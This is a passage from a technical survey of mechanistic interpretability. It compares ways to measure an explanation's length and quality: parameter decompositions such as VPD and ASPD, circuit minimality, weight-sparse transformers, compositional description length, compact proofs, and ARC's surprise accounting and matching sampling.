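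But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained under. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues swapped the conditions, the increase in loss rose to 2.9–3.5 for the first group and 1.6–2.2 for the second, while VPD's stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, which improves behavioural faithfulness without matching the network's internal steps. So at equal sparsity, comparing only final outputs can favour the less mechanistically faithful explanation.

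Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether subcomponents were interpretable. They gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and had it pick out the odd one. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers discarded importances below 0.1. This cutoff raises the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

### Tests on larger models

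The least favourable evidence for VPD so far is in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which applied it to one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. On the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20, VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 but only 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. Discarding importances below 0.1 raised the score to 0.53 on GPT-2, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen.

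They also deleted the subcomponents that seemed to affect a chosen SAE feature most, and measured how far the effects were confined to that feature. The effects were no more confined than when subcomponents were deleted at random, with ratios of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 on the three models, where 1 means no improvement over random deletion. Their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), had ratios of 3.1, 2.7 and 6.7, and intruder scores between 0.57 and 0.68.

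The settings may explain part of VPD's poor performance. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the weight of the importance penalty and the two learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty weight for all three models. They also tried adjusting it automatically to reach a target sparsity, but this did not help on the two larger models. Their runs used 2 billion tokens, whereas the original decomposition used about 13 billion, calculated from its batch size and number of steps. Their results show that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, but better settings or longer training might still work.

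ASPD also differs in what it describes, because it ties each subcomponent to a feature of the activations and trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output of a single matrix, with a fixed average of 32 active at a time. The subcomponents no longer have to add up to the original weights or withstand arbitrary ablations. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements after finding that they made a closely related method worse and had mixed effects on VPD. They still think the ablation requirement is useful because it prevents feature splitting by design, but they doubt that fully independent components can be achieved in practice.

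Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe decomposing a large model as risky because it takes so much compute. They propose recovering only the components that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt or a larger subtask. The method seeks a short description only for those inputs, and one high-rank component handles everything else. On transformers trained on The Pile, it recovered reproducible, mechanistically faithful circuits, including a submodel that deals only with CSS, the language for styling web pages.

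## How can competing circuit explanations be ranked by their length?

VPD lists the subcomponents that matter on an input but not how they connect, so it gives only an indirect account of the computation Bushnaq and colleagues want to describe. A circuit directly describes part of that computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons, attention heads or features, and its edges show which units pass values to which others.

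Researchers usually rank circuits by the number of nodes or edges they need to reach a fixed faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they keep the circuit, ablate everything else and check how much of the network's behaviour remains. Suppose a network scores the right form of a verb 4 points higher than the wrong one, and ablating every node reduces this gap to 0. A circuit that keeps the gap at 3.8 is 95% faithful. If two circuits reach this level, the smaller one counts as the better explanation.

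### From counts to bits

Like L0, a count of nodes does not account for how many units there were to choose from. Naming k nodes out of N takes log₂ C(N, k) bits. Naming a circuit of 20 nodes from a network of 1,000 takes about 138 bits, while naming a circuit of 10 features from a dictionary of a million takes about 177.5 bits, which is 29% more for half as many nodes.

In language models, the choice of unit makes a much larger difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models at two levels of detail. For each input, they kept the units with the largest estimated effect on the answer, for example the top 10%. At the coarse level, the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 of these, and specifying which 23 are in the circuit takes about 105 bits. At the fine level, the units are individual MLP neurons.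 Every model has at least 229,376 of them, and specifying a tenth of 229,376 neurons takes about 107,600 bits.

If many inputs use the same units, one list of units can cover them all. Li and Subramani looked for units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples. With one of their two methods for estimating effects, these units made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit at the coarse level, but only 3.9% at the neuron level. A neuron-level description therefore needs an almost entirely new list for each input.

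The coarse circuits are short partly because they leave so much out. Ablating a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the units in these circuits were MLP blocks. Naming one block takes less than 8 bits. But a block in Gemma 2 2B has about 64 million weights, and the description leaves out what those weights do.

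Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the extreme case. Any network is a circuit with a single node, whose function is everything the network computes. As with an undivided network in APD, naming it takes no bits, so a useful measure also has to include the nodes' functions:

length = log₂ C(N, k) + the bits needed to state each node's function.

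Describing a component usually takes far more bits than naming it. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so naming one takes about 15 bits. Writing out its 768 input and 768 output weights takes 12,288 bits at 8 bits each. A reader who already has the network can look these weights up, but still has to work out what they do.

Sun and Toneva also propose interpretive compression, a measure of how abstract an explanation is. It is the largest distance between the internal values of any two networks that implement the explanation. The explanation "combine the two permutations" would score high because very different networks implement it. They do not measure this in bits, and their experiments test whether two models share an explanation rather than which explanation of a model is better.

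### What makes a circuit minimal?

A circuit can look minimal even when a much smaller one exists. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality with a toy network. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes with these values:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network applies XOR to all six nodes, and because equal values cancel, its output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its nodes is also x₂ for every input.

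The table adds two description lengths for each of their examples. The last column includes 4 bits to specify each node's function, since there are 16 possible functions of two binary inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Bits to name nodes | Bits with functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ | 2.6 | 22.6 |
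| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 4.3 | 16.3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Naming five of the six nodes takes no more bits than naming one, because one can just name the node left out. The length falls with the number of nodes only when the description includes the functions.

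Many discovery methods start from the whole network and remove components one at a time, as long as the circuit stays faithful. Repeating this until no single component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search needs far fewer tests but guarantees only quasi-minimality. Neither method rules out pairs like v₂ and v₃, which cancel each other and can only be removed together.

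The simple one-at-a-time search guarantees subset-minimality if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds for a stricter test of faithfulness. This test requires the circuit's output to stay within tolerance for every input in a continuous range, while the ablated parts take any combination of values from a range at least as wide.

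This property also lets them look for the smallest circuit. They define a blocking set as a group of components from which every faithful circuit needs at least one. If the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, the smallest selection with a member from each is {a, c}, so every faithful circuit has at least two components. If each component had a fixed length in bits, the same method could find the shortest circuit by choosing the selection with the lowest total length.

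Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on small image-processing networks. On handwritten digits, circuits that only had to be faithful on sampled inputs averaged 12.6 neurons, but just 19% of them stayed within tolerance over a continuous neighbourhood of those inputs. Circuits proven faithful over the whole neighbourhood averaged 15.8 neurons and took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for the sampled circuits. The sampled circuits were therefore smaller in part because they met a weaker requirement. The next section covers whether the length of the proofs should count too.

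The values that replace ablated activations also affect circuit size. In another experiment on the same digits, circuits averaged 20.0 neurons when zeros replaced the ablated activations, and 17.0 when the circuit had to work for a range of values that those activations could take.

In some runs, the circuit was as small as the blocking sets allow, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists. Current verification tools cannot provide such proofs for the largest models.

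### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another way to get small circuits is to train networks that have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models for Python code this way. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. In the circuits, each non-zero weight is an edge, and the nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the vector that passes between layers.

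They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, with every other node fixed at its average activation. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

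The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges, so picking out the 9 takes log₂ C(41, 9), or about 28 bits. The diagram of a circuit for counting nested brackets has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but picking those 4 from the 283 edges in its components also takes about 28 bits. The diagram leaves out parts with another 1,217 edges, and picking 4 from all 1,500 would take about 38 bits. Gao and colleagues also removed redundant parts of this circuit by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate, changes that an edge count does not include.

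In one study, larger models with the same number of non-zero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Their circuits' description length falls slightly less than their edge count, because each edge takes more bits to locate in a larger model. When one weight in a thousand is non-zero, recording which ones they are takes about 11.4 bits per non-zero weight, and doubling the model's size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed adds about one more. If each edge in a circuit takes this many bits to locate, the circuit in the doubled model needs at least 8% fewer edges to have a shorter description.

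Edge counts also ignore how much information each node carries. Gao and colleagues tested this by restricting every node in a circuit to two possible values, which often worked, although the results were noisy. Models with more non-zero weights generally tolerated the restriction better, but their circuits were larger. A code that includes the nodes' values could therefore favour a different level of sparsity from an edge count. Some understandable nodes need more than two values, such as a node that distinguishes between text outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list.

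These experiments compare circuits in different networks, so they do not show which of two explanations of the same network is better. To explain existing dense models, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate activations between the dense and sparse models. In two examples, changing one node in the sparse model shifted the dense model's answer in the expected direction, but they call this work preliminary.

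### Compositional description length

Gauderis and colleagues propose a measure that includes both the connections and the functions. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. Each box is a component, and the wires carry values between boxes. The compositional description length is

L = wiring + components + interpretation.

The wiring term is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram. The component term covers the function inside each box, such as the weights of a matrix, and counts a function only once even if several boxes use it. The interpretation term covers the rule that translates these functions into concepts a person understands, and it depends on who is reading. The wiring and component terms depend only on the model, so software can minimise them. Gauderis and colleagues call the sum of these two terms the representation complexity.

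This total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible explanation. The functions and the wiring are enough to rebuild the whole model, and applying the translation rule to the model produces the explanation. Sending all three is therefore one way to send the explanation, and the shortest way cannot be longer. (Formal results of this kind usually allow a few extra bits for the instructions that combine the pieces.) But a decomposition with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a shorter explanation, because the other decomposition's explanation may be much shorter than its own bound.

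Gauderis and colleagues also give a parsimony criterion for deciding when to replace one decomposition with another that computes the same function. The new decomposition is better if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. If it saves 80 bits but its unfamiliar components take 100 more bits to interpret, the total rises by 20. This could happen when nonlinear components replace linear ones that matched human concepts more directly. The criterion follows from the definition of L, so it is not evidence that compact decompositions are easier to understand. So that shorter descriptions are also easier to understand, they suggest a code that gives shorter lengths to structures people find easier to interpret.

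Their worked example is a linear model that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. The features arrive in groups of 8, 24 and 32. There are three decompositions:

- **Single matrix:** one 4 × 64 matrix computes all the scores. The diagram has 3 boxes and wires, and 256 weights.
- **Entangled:** a 4 × 32 matrix processes the first two groups, and its output goes to both an animal matrix and a colour matrix. The colour matrix also reads the third group. This takes 10 boxes and wires, and 208 weights.
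- **Separated:** the colour matrix reads only the third group, which leaves 9 boxes and wires, and 200 weights.

At 16 bits per box or wire and 8 bits per weight, the single matrix takes 3 × 16 + 256 × 8 = 2,096 bits. The entangled version takes 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 bits, and the separated version takes 144 + 1,600 = 1,744. Separating the tasks removes one wire and eight weights, which must have had no effect because the model still computes the same function. Gauderis and colleagues argue that the separation does not make the parts harder to interpret, so they prefer the separated version without quantifying the interpretation term.

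The separated version can be made much shorter still. Its animal scores come from a 4 × 32 matrix followed by a 2 × 4 matrix, and because the model is linear, these can be multiplied into a single 2 × 32 matrix. The shortened version has 7 boxes and wires and 128 weights, or 1,136 bits. It gives the same outputs but omits the four intermediate values, so it is acceptable only if the tolerance does not require matching them.

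| Bits per box or wire | Bits per weight | Single matrix | Entangled | Separated | Separated, animal matrices merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 2,096 | 1,824 | 1,744 | 1,136 |
| 64 | 8 | 2,240 | 2,304 | 2,176 | 1,472 |
| 80 | 8 | 2,288 | 2,464 | 2,320 | 1,584 |
| 16 | 1 | 304 | 368 | 344 | 240 |

Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit counts matter less than the direction of the inequality. That is true of the entangled and separated versions, because the separated one has fewer weights, boxes and wires. But the single matrix becomes shorter than the separated version once a box or wire takes more than about 9.3 times as many bits as a weight.

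A large network could also need so much wiring that nobody could follow the diagram. Gauderis and colleagues respond by citing a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from a manageable number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables. The theorem does not show that a trained network is organised in this way, or how to find the pieces.

### Rankings of real models

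No published study appears to have calculated compositional description length for a real model. Hadad and colleagues compared circuits for the same image networks, and two other groups compared explanations of the same language models, but all three counted nodes or edges instead of bits.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features, but they had used the MLPs' outputs as the neurons. Using the activations inside the MLPs instead reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 100. SAE features still had a small advantage, but a better method of estimating each node's effect closed the gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The earlier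 ranking had depended partly on how well researchers searched for neuron circuits.

For the same number of nodes, listing neurons takes slightly fewer bits than listing SAE features. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and SAEs of the size used here have about 1.05 million features across its 32 layers. Naming 200 neurons takes about 2,516 bits, and naming 200 features takes about 2,755. Arora and colleagues treat the same unit at different positions in the text as separate nodes, so with eight positions each list needs another 600 bits. A reader who has only the original network would also need the SAE's definitions of its features. The comparison also allowed an SAE's reconstruction error to count as a node, although this error is a vector of 4,096 numbers with no interpretation.

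Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, compared several ways of dividing up the same weight matrix. Their own method approximates it as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit reads from some input dimensions and writes to some output dimensions, and every non-zero weight in a unit counts as an edge. They compared this method with transcoders and a variant of VPD on GPT-2 and on Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. They trained the variant to match the matrix's output because the original VPD did not reproduce the model accurately enough.

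They compared circuits only when the full decompositions gave prediction losses within 0.001 of each other. On four tasks in GPT-2, their circuits needed substantially fewer edges than the alternatives to preserve the model's behaviour, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. Singular value decomposition splits the GPT-2 matrix without error, but it also led to circuits with more edges. Its units connect to almost every input and output dimension, so even a circuit with few units has many edges.

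Converting edges to bits reduces this advantage, because the description of a sparse unit must also specify which of its weights are non-zero. In the GPT-2 matrix, a fully connected unit has 3,840 weights, which take 30,720 bits at 8 bits each. If the sparse version has 768 units and half as many non-zero weights as the original matrix, each unit has 1,536 edges on average. Their values take 12,288 bits and their positions about 3,730, or roughly 16,000 in total. The sparse unit has 40% as many edges as the fully connected one but takes 52% as many bits. If a circuit of fully connected units needed only 45% as many units as the sparse circuit, it would have more edges but a shorter description.

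## Should an explanation also be charged for the work of checking it?

A circuit's description length doesn't include the work of checking that the circuit fits the network. Suppose a small transformer has to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Printing its 8,320 weights at 8 bits each takes 66,560 bits, and "it outputs the largest number" takes far fewer. But a reader with only the weights and that sentence would still have to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs to find out how often the network is right.

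One approach is to count the computation needed to check an explanation, as researchers do with compact proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the first work on compact proofs, also developed a measure called surprise accounting.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy is at least b, whatever the weights. The argument is much shorter than the list of weights, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The tightness of the bound is b divided by the true accuracy.

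In episode 40 of AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross said that a proof's length includes only the time needed to check it, not the time someone spends studying the network or searching for the proof.

Anyone can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on some of the inputs and assuming it gets the rest wrong. If it answers half of all the inputs correctly, its accuracy is at least 50%, and the bound rises in proportion to the computation. An explanation is useful if it gives a better bound than this for the same number of operations.

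In terms of a two-part code, the number of operations takes the place of L(M), and the gap between the bound and the true accuracy takes the place of L(D|M). These cannot be added because they have different units, but one can still set a tolerance for the gap and look for the shortest proof that meets it. A loose bound does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because a correct explanation may be hard to prove.

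### Proofs for a network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these transformers, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each has a single attention head, which gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The weight grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of one, so 12 gets about 12 times the weight of 10.

They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows five of them, with averages over all 151 networks.

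| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified to low rank | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on the relevant sequences, it is also right on sequences that combine them to include more numbers. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however many numbers the network receives. The proof takes an estimated 4 million times fewer operations than running all 16.8 million inputs, about as many as running four of them.

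The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all numbers well below the maximum together and assume the worst case within that group.

The last column is the closest to a description length. It counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's structural assumptions are correct. Without an explanation, describing the behaviour takes a table of 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. At 8 bits per number, the table takes 8.6 billion bits, compared with about 131,000 bits for the cubic proof. Across all the strategies, proofs that left fewer free parameters tended to be shorter.

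The trade-off is less convincing among the sub-cubic proofs in the experiment, which all took roughly 2 to 4 million operations but gave bounds ranging from 70% to almost zero. Additional assumptions about the network therefore saved little work at this size. Their advantage is mainly that the number of operations grows more slowly as networks get larger.

The cubic proof scales well to longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running them on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

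Gross and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations give tighter bounds at a fixed length. Some of their proofs replace the matrix that determines attention with a rank-one matrix. The bounds were tighter for networks whose real matrix was closer to rank one, but even in the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness.

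### Why noise makes proofs longer

An explanation usually leaves small errors with no known pattern. In the earlier example of 1,000 contributions of +0.01 or −0.01, random signs typically gave a total of around 0.3, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the contributions has to allow for a total of 10. To prove that the total is smaller, the program has to read all the signs and add up the contributions, which takes more operations.

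The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, and approximating each leaves an error. In slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the largest difference within a row of the combined error is about 1.8. A method that takes less computation but still multiplies some of the matrices bounds this difference at 5.7. Bounding the effect of each matrix in turn gives 97, which is too large to prove anything useful about the network's accuracy.

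Gross told Filan that some of this noise does nothing, so further training might remove it. Other noise comes from circuits that the network needs for different tasks. Features that use random directions in a large space barely interfere, because those directions are nearly perpendicular. Proving this for 1,000 directions by direct comparison means checking 499,500 pairs. Gross suggested replacing random arrangements with systematic ones whose overlap is easier to bound.

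### Addition on a circle

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP in a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network works as follows:

1. It represents each number as a point on a circle. The number a has the angle ka, where k = 2πf/59 and f is a whole number called the frequency. The main network studied uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.
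2. It averages the points for a and b. The midpoint lies along the line through the centre at the angle k(a + b)/2, which is half the angle of the sum.
3. The MLP doubles this angle to k(a + b).
4. The network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. For 40 + 30 at f = 12, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer, 11, and 0.99 for 16. At f = 18, it is still 1 for 11 but −0.99 for 16, so adding the scores from the two frequencies separates the answers.

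Researchers already knew that the MLP doubled the angle, but they had established this by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues explained how its neurons do it. Each neuron has a phase φ, which is an angle that shifts its input. Apart from scaling, its activation is ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), and it contributes to the score for c with a weight of cos(kc + 2φ). The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all neurons approximates an integral:

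∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, with its weights setting the rectangle's width and its phase setting where to measure the height.

This makes a short proof possible. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the first half is linear and easy to compress separately. For the other half, the curve's slope stays between -2 and 2, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the measured height by at most twice the distance from the point of measurement. Adding up these maximum errors takes a single pass over the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c.

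Running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million, operations. Checking a proof whose length is proportional to the number of weights takes on the order of 69,000 operations, ignoring constant factors.

Across the four frequencies, the proof guarantees a relative error of at most 48–70%, while the actual error is 3–5%. Part of the difference arises because overlaps and gaps between neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The proof also covers only the MLP's calculation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

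In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. These networks had 358 network-frequency pairs, and the measured errors were below 10% in 82% of the pairs. For those pairs, the median proven error was 47% of the bound available without the explanation.

Researchers can also use compact proofs to compare explanations of the same network. Wu and colleagues did this for networks that multiply group elements, a family that includes the permutation network. Their more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

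### Proofs based on learned features

People wrote all these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, which is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The program first calculates how well the network would perform if the crosscoder were perfect. It then bounds the error of each layer, using the formula

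error after a layer ≤ K × previous error + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 at each step, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over the next three layers. For real crosscoders, the errors were too large to prove anything useful about a full model, although the method did give informative bounds for single MLP layers.

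Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer retained 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. L0 counts features per input, so it would not reveal this difference.

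In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead prove an upper limit on how far an SAE's output can differ from the original model's when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In description-length terms, they test whether the SAE stays within the tolerance in the worst case. They also search for inputs that produce large errors, which gives a lower limit on the worst-case error. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the rise in the upper limit was not just a result of loose proofs.

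They then retrained the SAE for layer 6 to make it easier to verify. This reduced the proven maximum error by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9, so the tighter guarantee did not require more active features. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. They verified each layer separately because current methods cannot handle the full model.

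### Surprise accounting

In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that proofs will not work for large networks because they have to rule out every possible interaction, even incidental ones. It is often hard to prove that there is no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer.

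ARC therefore uses heuristic explanations, which treat parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Their conclusions can change if someone later finds more structure. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC wrote a heuristic version of the cubic proof that approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

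Surprise accounting measures the quality of such an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term measures how many things about the network had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to hold, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

Hilton illustrates this with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each process all eight inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

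| Explanation | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each of the 256 outputs adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four input combinations. Stating that the final gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation, because it could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits.

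The NOT gates in the two halves match in some layers and are opposite in another. Specifying this pattern takes 15 more bits, one for each pair of corresponding positions. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, so the estimated chance of TRUE rises from 75% to 78.125%. On its own, this hardly changes the total.

The last pattern is that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. The seven pairs add seven bits. The bottom half now always gives the opposite answer to the top half, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so in this case the explanation also proves that the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

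### How surprise accounting differs from MDL

Both terms are in bits, so one can add them, as in a two-part code. In reply to a reader, Hilton said that MDL selects a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of a given model. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, MDL would choose a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit gives the same outputs but does not explain why the original circuit produces them.

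MDL can avoid this if the circuit itself is the data, as in much of the work on networks, but it still differs from surprise accounting. The circuit has 15 AND or OR gates and 30 places where a NOT gate might go, so it takes 45 bits to write down. Once the reader knows the full pattern, 23 of these choices follow from the other 22. Under MDL, the pattern therefore saves 23 bits, minus the bits needed to state it. Surprise accounting instead adds 23 bits, because a random circuit would have this pattern only once in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) cases. The pattern is still worth including because it removes all 256 bits of surprise about the outputs.

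These figures depend on what counts as a random circuit. Hilton acknowledged that counting one bit for the OR gate assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that the only options are AND and OR. If a third kind of gate were equally likely, each gate choice would take log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and the full explanation would take 27.7 bits instead of 23. If half of all circuits consisted of a random half and its negation joined by an OR gate, noticing this structure would take only one bit. Hilton described the arbitrary choice of reference class as an unresolved obstacle to formalising surprise accounting. Finding a standard prior over circuits is therefore the same kind of problem as choosing a code for hypotheses in MDL.

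### Limiting the computation

Surprise accounting does not count the computation needed to derive a network's behaviour from the explanation. ARC added a limit on that computation in 2025, when Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* proposed the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of its parameters, that lets an estimator predict average outputs at least as well as random sampling can in the same time.

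For a tolerance ε, the estimator gets about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error can be at most ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.1, that is the time of about 100 runs and a squared error of at most 1% of the variance. The estimator also cannot assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. An explanation could satisfy these conditions by stating the average output, so the final version of the principle requires good estimates across randomly chosen questions about the network.

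Unlike a compact proof, the explanation does not have to be verifiable. Neyman argues that it is enough to guarantee that the resulting estimates are accurate on average, if a program builds explanations while networks train. To verify the explanation as well, the estimator would need its permitted time multiplied by roughly the size of the network's parameters, which Neyman considers impractical.

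| Approach | Stating the explanation | Using or checking it | Finding it | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code | bits | not counted | not counted | bits |
| Compact proof | only the time to read it | operations | not counted | gap between bound and true accuracy |
| Surprise accounting | bits of coincidence | not counted | not counted | bits |
| Matching sampling | limited to about the size of the parameters | limited to the time for sampling | limited to about the training time in one version | no worse than sampling |

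Progress has been greatest on networks with random weights, which need no special explanation. In mid-2026, Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that an algorithm can estimate the average output of random MLPs more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder because the estimator also needs a description of the structure that training added. Winer said ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

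Winer's best guess is that compression can convey this structure. One relevant measure is sophistication, which is, informally, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is typical, leaving only patternless details to specify. This is close to a two-part code, but the shortest program may take too long to run. For example, the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the weights of the network AlphaZero, but only by repeating its training. Winer therefore suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

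## Does the encoding language change which explanation is shortest?

An explanation can be short in one encoding language and long in another. An encoding language consists of the primitives, the code and the numerical precision used to write an explanation. Counting an explanation's bits requires choosing a language first, just as Hilton had to choose the set of circuits an OR gate might have come from before saying how surprising the gate was. A theorem about computer programs limits how much the choice of language can matter. But many explanations of networks are too short for the theorem to help, and it usually doesn't cover the codes that researchers use for networks.

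### The invariance theorem

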